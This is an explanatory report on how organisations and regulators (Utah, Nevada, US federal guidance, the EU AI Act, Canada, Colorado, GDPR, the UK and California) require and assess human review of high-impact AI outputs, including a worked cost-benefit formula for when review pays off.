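# Human review of high-impact generative AI outputs, and the boards that approve new deployments

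## What is reviewed, by whom, and at what point?

Generative AI is software that produces text, images or computer code on request. The kind most relevant to offices and clinics is the language model, which is trained on a very large body of text and writes piece by piece, choosing each piece to fit what came before. Some organisations now use these models where a mistake can do real harm. According to AP (2026), Nevada's employment agency was rolling one out in March 2026 to help decide appeals over unemployment benefits. In Utah, a chatbot handles prescription renewals for people with chronic conditions.

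An *output review* is a person's check of one generated output, or one proposed action, before it takes effect. A *deployment review* is an organisation's decision on whether, where and under what conditions it may use an AI system. A *governance board* is the standing group that carries out or supervises deployment review, whether it is called an AI council, an ethics committee or something else. Both reviews matter most in a *high-impact use*, where the AI's output is a main basis for a decision with serious effects on someone's rights, safety or access to services.

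A reviewer looks at one claimant or one prescription, while a board mostly looks at test results, error rates and complaints. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction between kinds of human oversight, using a hospital as its example. A radiologist corrects an AI-written report about a single patient. A system designer watches many reports for drift, a change in the model's performance over time. A compliance officer reads patients' complaints and can order the developers to retrain the model. The radiologist is doing output review, and a board depends on what the other two find.

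### What the board decides about review

When a board approves a system, it also decides which outputs a person must review before they take effect, who that person should be, and what evidence would justify reviewing fewer outputs.

The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) describes three phases of physician review for prescription renewals by Doctronic's chatbot. At first, a licensed physician approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. If the system proves consistently safe, physicians review each renewal soon after it has gone out. If it stays safe, they check a random sample. In July 2026, doctors were still reviewing every order, and the company expected to move to full automation soon, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026).

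The reviewers supply much of the evidence for each step. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires monthly figures on how often physicians agree with the chatbot and allows the office to end the arrangement at any time. Conditions can also tighten during a pilot. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical licensing board, lists the removal of one drug and outside validation of the company's data among the changes to the pilot.

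In a joint letter to the chair of the licensing board, the American College of Physicians objected that agreement rates do not by themselves establish that the tool is safe to work alone. The College added that a refill request is sometimes when a doctor notices that a patient is getting worse. According to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), physicians were to review the output for the first 250 patients. Even with a true serious-error rate of 1.2%, a system would have about a one-in-twenty chance of making no serious errors in 250 independent cases, and that rate would affect many patients over many thousands of renewals.

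A board can use *triage*, sorting outputs or proposed deployments by risk so that reviewers give the riskier ones more attention. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, recommends something similar. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) suggests two independent reviewers for decisions with legal effects or a high impact on someone's rights, and audits of a sample of decision logs, with 10% as an example rate. Under the checklist, a system that needs frequent human intervention to work properly should not go into production until the organisation has dealt with the underlying risks. The checklist gives no figure for "frequent", so a board has to choose one.

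### In the loop, on the loop, and afterwards

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase *human in the loop* to aviation, where the person must prevent harm; autonomous weapons, where the person must authorise consequential actions; and machine learning, where people's responses become training data. Because of these varied origins, the phrase can describe almost any arrangement that involves a person.

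Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, offer a sharper definition based on what happens if the person does nothing. If no decision comes out, the person is *in the loop* and works as a gate, as with an approval button. If the decision goes ahead anyway, but the person could have stopped or changed it, the person is *on the loop* and works as a switch, as with a ten-minute window for a veto. The two can look much the same on a screen, but when a reviewer is absent, cases pile up behind a gate and go out unread behind a switch.

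Baum and Laux focus on whether someone can step in before the output takes effect. Delay alone does not change much, since an agency that holds the day's letters overnight and releases them after a morning check can still stop a bad one. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) treats the point before the output takes effect as the most consequential moment for oversight, for the same reason.

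Audits and appeals happen after a decision has been made. An audit can improve future decisions, but it does not in itself correct the past decisions it examines. An appeal can reverse an individual decision, but the person harmed by the error has to pursue it. *Deloitte-run systems denied Medicaid to disabled people* (Pradhan, Liss and Wells, 2026) reports the case of Marie Noon, a Michigan woman who qualified for Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, but lost her coverage in 2025 because of an error in the state's benefits system. She needed months of pushback to get the decision reversed and wanted to give up several times, even though she is a former bank manager and comfortable with technology. The report does not describe the system as generative AI, but a claimant who received a wrong letter from a language model would have to contest it in the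 same way.

People can also control a system in advance by setting limits on what it may do and revising them as results come in. For instance, Utah's chatbot is not allowed to renew prescriptions for controlled substances. Baum and Laux call this anticipatory control, and much of what a governance board does fits that description.

Review is harder to time for an *agent*, an AI system that takes actions, such as sending email or making payments, as well as producing text. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves an agent's general plan cannot catch a mistake in its low-level details. If the agent asks for approval only after taking an irreversible action, the reviewer is merely notified and cannot prevent it.

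In the interviews for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), nearly all practitioners treated a human in the loop as today's default, and many expected a move to looser supervision. One, speaking about the energy industry, hoped to "incrementally release the human" as confidence grew. Utah's phases also loosen supervision over time.

However, a gate does not ensure that the reviewer thinks about the decision. *Nominal review* is approval by a person who lacks the time, information, skill or authority to decide otherwise. Baum and Laux argue that someone who clicks "approve" on every case is in the loop but provides no oversight, and that a well-prepared supervisor who can switch the system off may protect people better. A board therefore learns little about the quality of a review by asking only whether somebody signed.

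### Why generated text is hard to check

Older decision software produced a score, and the official weighed it against everything else they knew about the case. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws on policing, argues that general-purpose AI takes over the official's analysis as well. To verify the result, the official would have to repeat the work that the system was supposed to save.

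Fluency makes this worse, because a language model writes equally smooth prose whether it is right or wrong. When a junior colleague has misunderstood a case, the draft is often muddled, which warns the supervisor. *Human Oversight for Generative AI*, a commentary on US government guidance, adds that the draft may already have framed the issue and ranked the options before the reviewer begins. These conditions encourage *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong, which experimenters have found even in experienced radiologists.

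Models also invent things, such as a date that nobody gave or a court case that never happened. A reviewer can check these errors because they appear in the text. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reports that Nevada's tool sometimes referred to an incorrect state law during tests, which a referee could spot by checking the statute. The tool also did not always gather information from all the documents in an appeal. That fault is harder for a reviewer to catch, because the ruling reads as if the missing document never existed. The agency's director said that both problems had since been fixed.

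It would help reviewers to know which drafts the model was unsure about. EDPS recommends that systems display a *confidence score*, a number for how certain the system is of an output, but also warns that automated systems often cannot reliably assess their own limits. Language models calculate the probability of each next piece of text, but a stock phrase can be very probable in a false sentence. If a reviewer asks the model how sure it is, the answer is also generated text. Either signal may carry some information, but a reviewer cannot read it as an error rate until somebody has tested it against cases with known answers.

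The policing argument, that real checking means doing the work again, seems too strong for errors on the page, since confirming a citation is usually quicker than finding the right law from scratch. It is close to the truth for omissions, because a reviewer has to read the file to find what the draft left out. Nevada estimates that the tool could issue a ruling in five minutes and that human review could add ten to thirty more, while the process without AI takes anywhere from ten minutes to several hours. The tool could therefore save a lot of time on a complicated appeal and possibly none on a simple one, but complicated appeals are also the ones where half an hour of review is least likely to be enough.

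### A benefits agency with 600 drafts a day

Suppose a hypothetical housing benefit agency uses a language model to draft 600 decisions a day, and 5% of them, or 30, are wrong, but nobody knows which. Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025) describes a similar arrangement, in which software compares a hearing transcript with earlier cases and the law, then recommends a decision for a referee to verify. Nevada's contract required a 90% success rate, which would allow 60 wrong drafts out of 600, so the hypothetical agency's model is fairly good.

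The board does its work before the system drafts its first letter. It reads an *impact assessment*, a written account of the system's purpose, test results, likely harms and safeguards, and learns about the 5% from trials on old cases. It decides that a reviewer must approve every letter. At Nevada's rate of ten to thirty minutes a case, review takes 100 to 300 staff hours a day, so somebody will soon ask under what conditions it could be reduced. Because one required safeguard, a translated appeal form, is not ready, the board grants a *waiver*, formal permission to use the system without it. Finally, a named official signs a *risk acceptance*, the decision to deploy despite the remaining risks.

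Then a claim comes in with an application, three payslips and a letter from the claimant's employer, who has cut her hours from the start of this month. The model adds up the payslips correctly and cites the right rule, but it leaves out the employer's letter and drafts a refusal because her income is too high.

The draft looks like all the others in the reviewer's queue. A reviewer who opens the file will find the letter and change the refusal to an award, but one who reads only the draft will find a correct sum, a real rule and a sensible conclusion, and will approve it. Once the refusal is posted, the claimant can appeal if she realises what went wrong and has the energy. An auditor might also come across her case, but a 10% sample has only a one-in-ten chance of including it.

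The *catch rate* is the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer corrects or blocks. If it were 60%, a figure used here only for illustration, reviewers would stop 18 of the 30 wrong drafts and 12 would go out. Reviewers also make *mistaken corrections*, changing or rejecting outputs that were right. If they did this to 2% of the 570 correct drafts, they would add about 11 wrong letters, and the agency would end the day with 23, compared with 30 without review. At a rate a little over 3%, the mistaken corrections would cancel out the benefit of review.

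The agency cannot learn any of this from its ordinary records. If the log shows that reviewers changed 29 drafts on Tuesday, they may have caught 18 errors and spoiled 11 good drafts, or they may have caught 29 of the 30 errors. If they approved everything unread on Wednesday, the log will show perfect agreement with the model, which someone might present to the board as a reason to review less. The agency can measure the catch rate with *seeded errors*, known mistakes that it places among real outputs. If reviewers correct 12 of 20, the board has a rough estimate of the share of real errors they catch. The agency also has to pull back the eight letters with uncorrected seeded errors before it sends the mail.

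## Which uses need a person's decision before the output takes effect?

The housing agency reviews all 600 of its daily drafts, which takes 100 to 300 staff hours. The agency probably also generates meeting notes and internal emails, and nobody proposes that a second person approve those. It needs a rule for deciding which outputs require approval.

Whether a use needs a person's decision first depends on how severe a mistake could be and whether anyone could undo it in time. If the agency wrongly refuses housing benefit, it can pay the arrears after an appeal, but it cannot undo an eviction that happened while the claimant was waiting. The number of people affected also matters. A wrong sentence on the agency's public guidance page can mislead everyone who reads it, not just the one household a wrong letter would harm, and a single review of that page protects all of them.

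Whether a use needs a person's decision also depends on how likely the output is to be wrong and how likely a reviewer is to notice. Reviewers are less likely to notice an error when the draft has left something out. Review also delays everyone in the queue, including people whose letters were right from the start.

### The US government's "principal basis" test

Laws and policies tend to use these factors to define a class of serious uses, then attach duties to that class. Among the rules of the US government, the European Union, Canada, South Korea and Colorado, only Canada's require a person to make the final decision across a broad class of serious cases. The others mostly require suitable oversight, or a human review afterwards if the affected person requests one.

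US federal agencies work under memorandum M-25-21 from the White House budget office, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). It defines AI as high-impact when its output "serves as a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on interests such as civil rights, privacy, health and safety, critical infrastructure, and access to housing, credit, jobs and critical government services. The definition therefore depends on both the weight of the output in the decision and the consequences of the decision. Spell-checking a deportation order is not a high-impact use because the spell-checker's output is not a principal basis for the order. Planning an office party with a chatbot is not one either, because the decisions involved have no significant effect on these interests.

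The memorandum also lists 15 categories of use that it presumes to be high-impact. Some involve physical danger, such as traffic control, robots that could injure people and handling hazardous chemicals. Others involve decisions about people, including medical diagnosis, bail and parole, immigration risk assessments, federal loans and benefits, and hiring and firing federal staff. The list also covers limits on protected speech and some kinds of translation. It is not exhaustive, so an agency cannot rule out a use just because it is not listed.

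An agency can rebut the presumption if an official explains in writing to the agency's chief AI officer why the use does not meet the definition, and the agency publishes a summary. This is slightly circular because the presumption covers only uses in which the output is a principal basis for the decision. If an agency persuades itself that the output is merely one input among many, the presumption doesn't apply and the agency has nothing to rebut.

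Vought states that a use can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision. This seems right. If adding a reviewer took a system out of the high-impact category, the agency would no longer have to test it and might never find out whether the reviewer was catching errors.

For high-impact uses, the memorandum requires testing before deployment, an impact assessment, continued monitoring, training for operators, and, where appropriate, a timely human review or appeal for people harmed by a decision. It also requires human oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases". It does not require a person to approve each output, so an agency could check a sample, or let the system act and give staff a way to stop it, as long as it could defend the arrangement as suitable. Small, short pilots are exempt from the full set of practices if the chief AI officer certifies them, but agencies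 must still apply them where they can.

### The EU classifies by purpose

The EU's AI Act classifies systems by purpose. Its Annex III names eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential private and public services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Within each area it lists specific uses, such as selecting job applicants, scoring creditworthiness or deciding who is eligible for public benefits. Only the listed uses are *high-risk*, the act's term for the class that carries heavy duties. A separate route covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

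The European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) are more direct about human reviewers than the American memorandum. They state that human involvement "has no effect on the classification", because it cannot change what a system is for. High-risk systems must have human oversight, so having it cannot exempt a system from being classified as high-risk.

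A provider, the company that supplies the system, can claim an exemption if the system poses no significant risk and meets one of four conditions. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, the system must perform a narrow procedural task, improve work that a human has already finished, detect patterns in past decisions without replacing human assessment, or do preparatory work for an assessment. Human involvement can help show that a task is preparatory, but adding an approval step is not enough to make a system low-risk. A system that profiles people cannot be exempt. Cooley, another law firm, notes that providers who claim the exemption must still register the system in an EU database.

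A test of purpose is hard to apply to general-purpose chatbots, since people use them for almost anything. The European Commission proposes to look at how the provider presents the product. If the provider offers it for broad use and does not consistently rule out high-risk uses, the product's intended purpose includes them. Prohibiting a use in the terms of service is not enough if the sales material promotes it.

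These duties are not yet in force. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the start for Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the start for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028, partly because the technical standards were late. Systems already in use by then come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, except that systems used by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A benefits office that installs a drafting tool now and doesn't change its design could therefore use it for more than three years before the high-risk duties apply.

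Even then, the act would not require the office to approve every letter. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee and override a high-risk system. The only outputs it requires people to confirm before acting on them are matches from remote biometric identification, which two people must normally verify.

### Canada, South Korea and Colorado

Canada's federal government comes closest to a direct answer. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, issued by the Treasury Board in 2019, covers systems used for administrative decisions. Departments fill in a questionnaire that places each system at one of four impact levels. These range from level I, where decisions have little or no impact and their effects are brief and reversible, to level IV, where the effects are very serious and irreversible. As issued, the directive allowed a system to decide without direct human involvement at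 levels I and II, but required a human to make the final decision at levels III and IV. This requirement depends on how severe and reversible the effects are, not on how often the system errs or whether a person would notice.

South Korea's AI Basic Act has been in force since January 2026. According to the World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment*, it places safety and transparency duties on operators of "high-impact" AI. The act identifies these systems by their effect on life, safety and basic rights in fields such as health care, hiring and lending. It calls for human management and supervision by operators, which is closer to the American "suitable" oversight than to Canada's requirement that a person make the final decision.

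Colorado repealed and replaced its 2024 AI act on 14 May 2026, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026), so a good deal of older commentary describes an act that no longer exists. The new law, SB 26-189, applies from 1 January 2027. It covers automated tools that "materially influence" decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and public services. 葉 (2026), in the Taiwanese news report *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任*, explains that a tool does this when it has a more than trivial effect on the outcome, for instance by ranking, scoring or recommending. This standard is easier to meet than "a principal basis". A score that a loan officer weighs along with five other factors might not be a principal basis for refusing the loan, but it could well materially influence the refusal.

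Colorado's amended AI law requires human review only after a decision has gone against the consumer, and only if the consumer asks for it. An organisation must give notice before it uses a covered tool. If the outcome is bad for the consumer, it has 30 days to explain the decision and the tool's part in it, and to say how the consumer can ask for "meaningful human review" and reconsideration. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) adds that banks must show customers the data AI used to deny a loan and let them correct mistakes. Because these steps come after the refusal, a bank could comply without anyone reading it before it goes out.

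The details are not final. The attorney general's office published interim draft rules on 6 October 2026 and set a hearing for 26 October. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). The office had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, and Crenshaw objected that this statement was not binding.

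Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reports that enforcement is suspended because the AI company xAI challenged the old act in court in April. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC* on 20 November, still gives 1 January as the deadline, the day California's rules on automated decisions also take effect. An organisation would be unwise to count on the suspension.

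### A rule of thumb

None of these classifications tells an agency whether reviewing a given kind of letter does any good. A rough calculation can help with that.

Let *p* be the chance that an output is wrong and *L* the loss if it goes out. Without review, the expected loss per output is *p·L*. Reviewers catch a share *d* of the wrong outputs, which is the catch rate, so with review the loss from errors falls to *p·(1−d)·L*. They also make mistaken corrections to a share *f* of the right outputs, at a cost of *M* each, which adds *(1−p)·f·M*. And every review has a cost *c*, in staff time and delay. Review is worthwhile if

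*p·L > p·(1−d)·L + (1−p)·f·M + c*

and, after subtracting the errors that slip through from both sides, this becomes

***p·d·L − (1−p)·f·M > c***

In words, the losses that reviewers prevent, minus the losses they cause, must exceed the cost of reviewing.

Suppose, using invented figures, that reviewers catch half of the wrong outputs and spoil 2% of the right ones. Each missed or introduced error costs $2,000, and each review costs $10. If 5% of outputs are wrong, review prevents $50 of loss per output and causes $38, and the net gain of $12 just covers the cost of the review. If the model improves and only 2% of outputs are wrong, review prevents $20 of loss per output and causes $39.20, a net loss of $19.20 before the cost of the review is included.

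Solving for *p* gives the error rate at which review starts to pay:

*p = (c + f·M) / (d·L + f·M)*

With these figures, the threshold is about 4.8%. It would be 1% if reviewers never spoiled a good output, so mistaken corrections raise the threshold much more than the reviewer's wages do.

The two kinds of mistake rarely do equal harm. Suppose that wrongly refusing a claim does $20,000 of harm, because people lose their homes, while wrongly paying one does $2,000. For a draft refusal, *L* is $20,000 and *M* is $2,000, and review is worthwhile once about 0.5% of drafts are wrong. For a draft award, the values are reversed, and review is worthwhile only if more than 29% of drafts are wrong. The same reviewers, with the same skill, could therefore be well worth having for refusals but do harm on awards.

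Choosing which cases to review can matter as much. If a fifth of the cases in the original example have complicated incomes and a 17% error rate, and the rest have a 2% error rate, the overall error rate is still 5%. Reviewing every case saves an average of $2 per case. Reviewing only the complicated fifth saves about $25 per case, averaged over the whole caseload, because reviewers no longer introduce errors into the simple ones. This works only if the agency can tell in advance which cases are complicated.

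The inequality only compares review with no review. If 20% of outputs were wrong, review would easily pass the test, cutting the expected cost from $400 to $242 per output. But the agency would still be much worse off than with an unreviewed system that was wrong 5% of the time, which would have an expected cost of $100 per output. With a 20% error rate, the agency should improve the system or stop using it. The formula also treats the catch rate as fixed, although reviewers may well look less closely when they rarely find anything.

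More importantly, the arithmetic leaves out how errors are distributed. If most of them fall on people with foreign documents, skipping review may look efficient while one group bears nearly all the harm. It also leaves out that people may have a claim to be heard by someone who can change the decision, even if the model is right more often than that person. Vought lists, among the sources of risk, uses of AI where people reasonably expect a human to be primarily responsible, and a lower error rate does not meet that expectation. It makes more sense to settle first where law or fairness calls for a human decision, and to use the arithmetic for the remaining cases.

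### A summary, a translation, a police report and a shutdown

An official who relies on an AI summary formally makes the decision, but the summary may still be a principal basis for it. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026), issued in August 2026 by the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, reasons that a summary of a job application is generally not a principal basis if it points back to the documents and the official independently reviews those documents and decides on them. The official's own reading then justifies the decision. If officials merely ratify what the AI produced, the use is high-impact, regardless of the written procedure.

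This definition is sensible, but an agency applies it by describing a workflow, and learns only later, if at all, whether officials really open the files when they are busy. Once the agency has decided that the use is not high-impact, M-25-21 no longer requires the testing and monitoring that could show otherwise. In FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objects that a tool can heavily influence an outcome and still escape the safeguards, and adds that a number of agencies already reason this way. Kupor attaches conditions, including checking samples for accuracy, with particular attention to results that would remove an applicant from consideration. These conditions only partly answer the objection, because each agency judges for itself whether its officials are independent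 enough.

The EU draft is stricter. Recruitment is on the Annex III list, and the European Commission would not exempt preparatory work that materially influences how someone examines an individual case. Summaries often have that influence. If a summary omits an employer's letter about reduced hours, even a conscientious official starts with a mistaken view of the case. At least for refusals, someone should read the record itself before the decision takes effect.

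The value of reviewing a translation depends on whether the reviewer can read the original. M-25-21 presumes that translation is high-impact when the responses are legally binding or when the exchange directly informs an agency's decision or action. The AI Act leans the other way, with a recital that gives the translation of initial documents as an example of preparatory work. The American approach seems better. If a claimant writes "I no longer live with him" and the translation reads "I live with him", an official who cannot read the original has no reason to doubt the flawless English. That official's catch rate for such errors, *d*, is close to zero, and with *d* at zero the left side of the inequality cannot be positive, however much is at stake. If the translation could decide the claim, a bilingual reviewer should check it before anyone relies on it, because a second official who reads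 only English would add cost without improving the chance of catching the error.

A police report is not itself a decision, which may be why it is hard to classify under the rules. The law enforcement category in M-25-21 includes identifying suspects, forecasting crime and monitoring social media, but does not mention drafting reports. A federal agency would therefore have to apply the general definition and consider what the report is for. The memorandum does not cover local police. A prosecutor deciding whether to bring charges may have little besides the report to go on, so it seems fair to treat the draft as high-impact.

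Software that drafts a police report from body-camera audio might add that the driver agreed to a search. The legality of everything the officer found may depend on that sentence, but a supervisor who was not there will probably approve it because it is short and routine. The officer might catch a mistake if they read the draft while they still remember the stop, before the text starts to replace their memory. The officer should therefore approve the report, and do so before filing it, since other people will soon copy from it. California has had a similar requirement since 2026. The officer must sign an AI-assisted report and confirm that its facts are correct. But an officer also has an interest in how the report describes the stop, so when a search is disputed, it would be wise for someone else to compare the draft with the recording.

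Some actions cannot wait for a person's approval. Suppose a system monitoring a gas network detects a sudden drop in pressure and can close a valve within a second. An operator would need two minutes to look at the readings, while gas may be filling a basement. In the inequality, the harm from delay is part of *c*, and here it can outweigh any benefit from the operator catching a false alarm. Vought accepts that requiring approval would not be feasible for such a safety mechanism, but still expects the agency to work out suitable oversight and accountability.

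The valve also shows that classifying a system as high-risk is separate from requiring a person to approve its output first. The AI Act's Annex III list includes safety components in the gas supply, and the European Union's 2026 amendments define a safety function as one intended to prevent or mitigate risks to health, safety or property. The system could therefore be legally high-risk because of the same action that nobody has time to approve.

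People can still make the decisions that allow more time. Before deployment, engineers can set the pressure at which the valve closes, test how often it closes for no reason, and make sure it does not cut off a hospital with no other source of heat. The system can close the valve by itself, but it should need a person's approval to reopen it, because gas may have collected in a building and pilot lights may have gone out. A mistaken restart could be worse than the original leak, while another half hour without heating is usually tolerable.

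## When does a person's approval count as a real decision?

An operator who approves reopening a gas valve may have checked that the pressure was steady and that nobody smelled gas, or may have clicked the button because a manager wanted the heating back on. The log looks the same in both cases, so it helps to ask what the operator was able to do.

The housing agency's mistaken refusal illustrates the conditions that matter most. The model had left out the employer's letter about the claimant's reduced hours. A reviewer has to *understand the output*, including the ways it tends to fail, because someone who thinks the model used every document will not look for one it skipped. The reviewer also needs *access to other evidence*, here the claimant's file, and enough *time* to check it. A quota of 100 drafts in an eight-hour day leaves less than five minutes for each, about half of Nevada's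 lowest estimate for checking a ruling. Finally, the reviewer needs the *authority* to turn the refusal into an award, since a comment attached for a manager may go unread.

The fifth condition is *freedom from penalty*, which is easy to overlook because written procedures rarely mention it. Suppose a reviewer can approve a draft with one click, but changing it means filling in a form and explaining the change to a supervisor who tracks disagreements. The reviewer formally has full authority to change the draft, but also has a reason not to. Reviewers can also be more likely to face a penalty for one kind of error than for another. If few wrongly refused claimants appeal but auditors check every large award, a reviewer who is 60% sure that a refusal is wrong may still find it safer to approve the refusal.

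If any of these conditions is missing, the review is likely to be nominal. But even all five only give the reviewer the chance to make a real decision, and they can still approve everything without reading it, or read carefully and miss the error. Some legal tests mainly concern what the reviewer was able to do, while others also cover what the reviewer did.

### Decisions "based solely on automated processing"

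Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*). If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person has the right to obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

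Article 22 applies to decisions that are "solely" automated. It would protect almost nobody if any click by a person were enough to exempt a decision, so European data protection authorities wrote in 2017 that human involvement must be meaningful. A decision is still covered if the person rubber-stamps every score.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose scores lenders use when deciding on loans. Without this ruling, the agency could argue that it decided nothing, and a lender could point to the employee who made the final decision. The case did not involve generated text, but the reasoning seems to carry over. If a vendor's software recommends that landlords refuse applicants, and the landlords nearly always follow its recommendations,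 the vendor might be found to have made the decisions itself.

A Dutch court looked more closely at the reviewers in a case where Uber had deactivated four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. According to *Uber judgment*, a commentary by the law firm BDK Advokati, Uber argued that its software only took the first step and that two members of its risk team made the final decision. Internal protocols required these employees to analyse other facts as well as the software's findings, so on paper the review looks fairly good.

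On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned a lower court's ruling and held that three of the four decisions were still solely automated. Uber had not explained how its employees had influenced the outcome, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers. Uber had held a personal interview with the fourth driver before the deactivation, and the court accepted that a human had really intervened. Fountain Court, a set of barristers' chambers, quotes the judges' finding that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act". TaxiPoint, a trade news site, reports that the staff worked in Krakow and that Uber had not made their qualifications clear.

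An interview can bring in information the software never had, such as the driver's explanation for a strange route, though it does not prove that anyone decided carefully. The ruling also shows the weakness of relying on a protocol. To defend its reviews, a company needs records of what reviewers did, ideally including cases where they disagreed with the software.

People outside the company can rarely see such records. In a companion case against Ola, another ride-hailing company, drivers asked for their data, including a "fraud probability score". WageIndicator's *April 2023* summary of the ruling reports that Ola had wrongly refused. The information must be complete enough for a driver to understand the reasons for a decision or challenge it.

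In August 2026, after complaints from 171 French drivers, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for other deactivations made between 2018 and 2022. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator, these decisions involved no human intervention. Uber has appealed, and a spokesperson told Sterling, in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, that its policies include human reviews. The Dutch authority's deputy chair said that a human should have looked at the decisions first, but looking alone would not have met the appeal court's 2023 standard.

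### The UK lets organisations choose

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since replaced Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Organisations may now make most such decisions, even significant ones, as long as they tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health records. The change took effect on 5 February 2026, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*.

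The act does not define "meaningful". The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, offers criteria in its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The reviewer should understand the system's logic and limits, take the relevant data into account, and have the discretion and authority to change the decision. The reviewer must check every decision before the organisation applies it to the person. Spot checks are not enough because nobody looks at the remaining cases. People who only design the system do not count as reviewers.

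Utah's prescription pilot shows how strict the ICO's test is. The pilot's second phase, in which physicians check renewals after they have gone out, would fail on timing. The third, in which they check only a random sample, would also fail because no physician would check the other renewals. Either phase might still be safe, but under UK law Utah would have to treat the renewals as automated decisions. The guidance is not final, and the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, still describes its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

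The ICO has also examined how employers use software that scores job applicants. Most told the regulator that the software only supported their decisions, because a hiring manager looked at the scores and selected the candidates. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* concludes that, in practice, employers were using the tools to make solely automated decisions. In one case study, the software marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review everyone, but concentrates on the greens, looks at some of the ambers and only glances at the reds before rejecting them.

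The same manager, using the same screen, can make a real decision about one candidate and just accept the score of another. The people who get the least attention are the ones the decision hurts. The average review time would hide this difference. If a manager spends ten minutes on each of 20 green candidates and three seconds on each of 180 red ones, the average is just over one minute, which is far from the time spent on either group. An organisation that wants to know whether its reviews are real should look at the rejections separately.

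The ICO lets employers either involve a person meaningfully in the decision about every candidate or admit that the decisions are automated and apply the safeguards. This has an advantage over the EU's approach. A company has a strong reason to pretend that somebody reviewed a decision if the law prohibits automating it, but in the UK automating it openly is often lawful. The disadvantage is that a rejected applicant may have to ask afterwards to get a human decision.

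### An exit in California, a duty in the EU's AI Act

California's new privacy rules also depend on whether a person is really involved. From 1 January 2027, a business that uses "automated decisionmaking technology" for significant decisions about consumers must give notice beforehand, offer an opt-out and answer requests for information about its use. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning the business uses the output "without human involvement". The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) quotes the three requirements for human involvement. The reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

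A use that meets all three requirements falls outside the rules on automated decisions. Meeting them therefore lets an organisation avoid burdensome compliance work, as an article in the National Law Review points out. That could be a good incentive, because a lender might spend the money on competent reviewers instead. But the lender could also write a procedure that copies the three requirements, give its reviewers forty seconds per loan and claim the same exemption. This evasion would be hard to catch, because borrowers who get no notice may never learn that software was involved.

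While California was writing the rules, several commenters objected that compancould escape them with minimal human involvement, as they said had happened under New York City's law on hiring algorithms. One group wanted the rules to require "sufficient authority, resources, and time". The California Privacy Protection Agency replied in *FSOR Appendix B* that a business cannot "self-certify out of coverage", and that analysing an output already includes devoting the necessary time and resources to it. This reading is sensible, but a company might contest it because the word "time" does not appear in the three requirements.

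The agency also states that a reviewer need not examine "all" information, only what is relevant. This is reasonable for a 900-page file, but it gives little protection against omissions.

Under California's rules, even a real review removes a person's right to a notice or an opt-out. If a trained employee spends half an hour on a loan application, the borrower has neither right, even if the employee misses a mistake. The other safeguards in the EU's AI Act and M-25-21 still apply when a human is involved, but neither rewards an organisation for employing good reviewers as California's exemption does.

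Article 14 of the AI Act requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its abilities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article makes the overseer personally liable.

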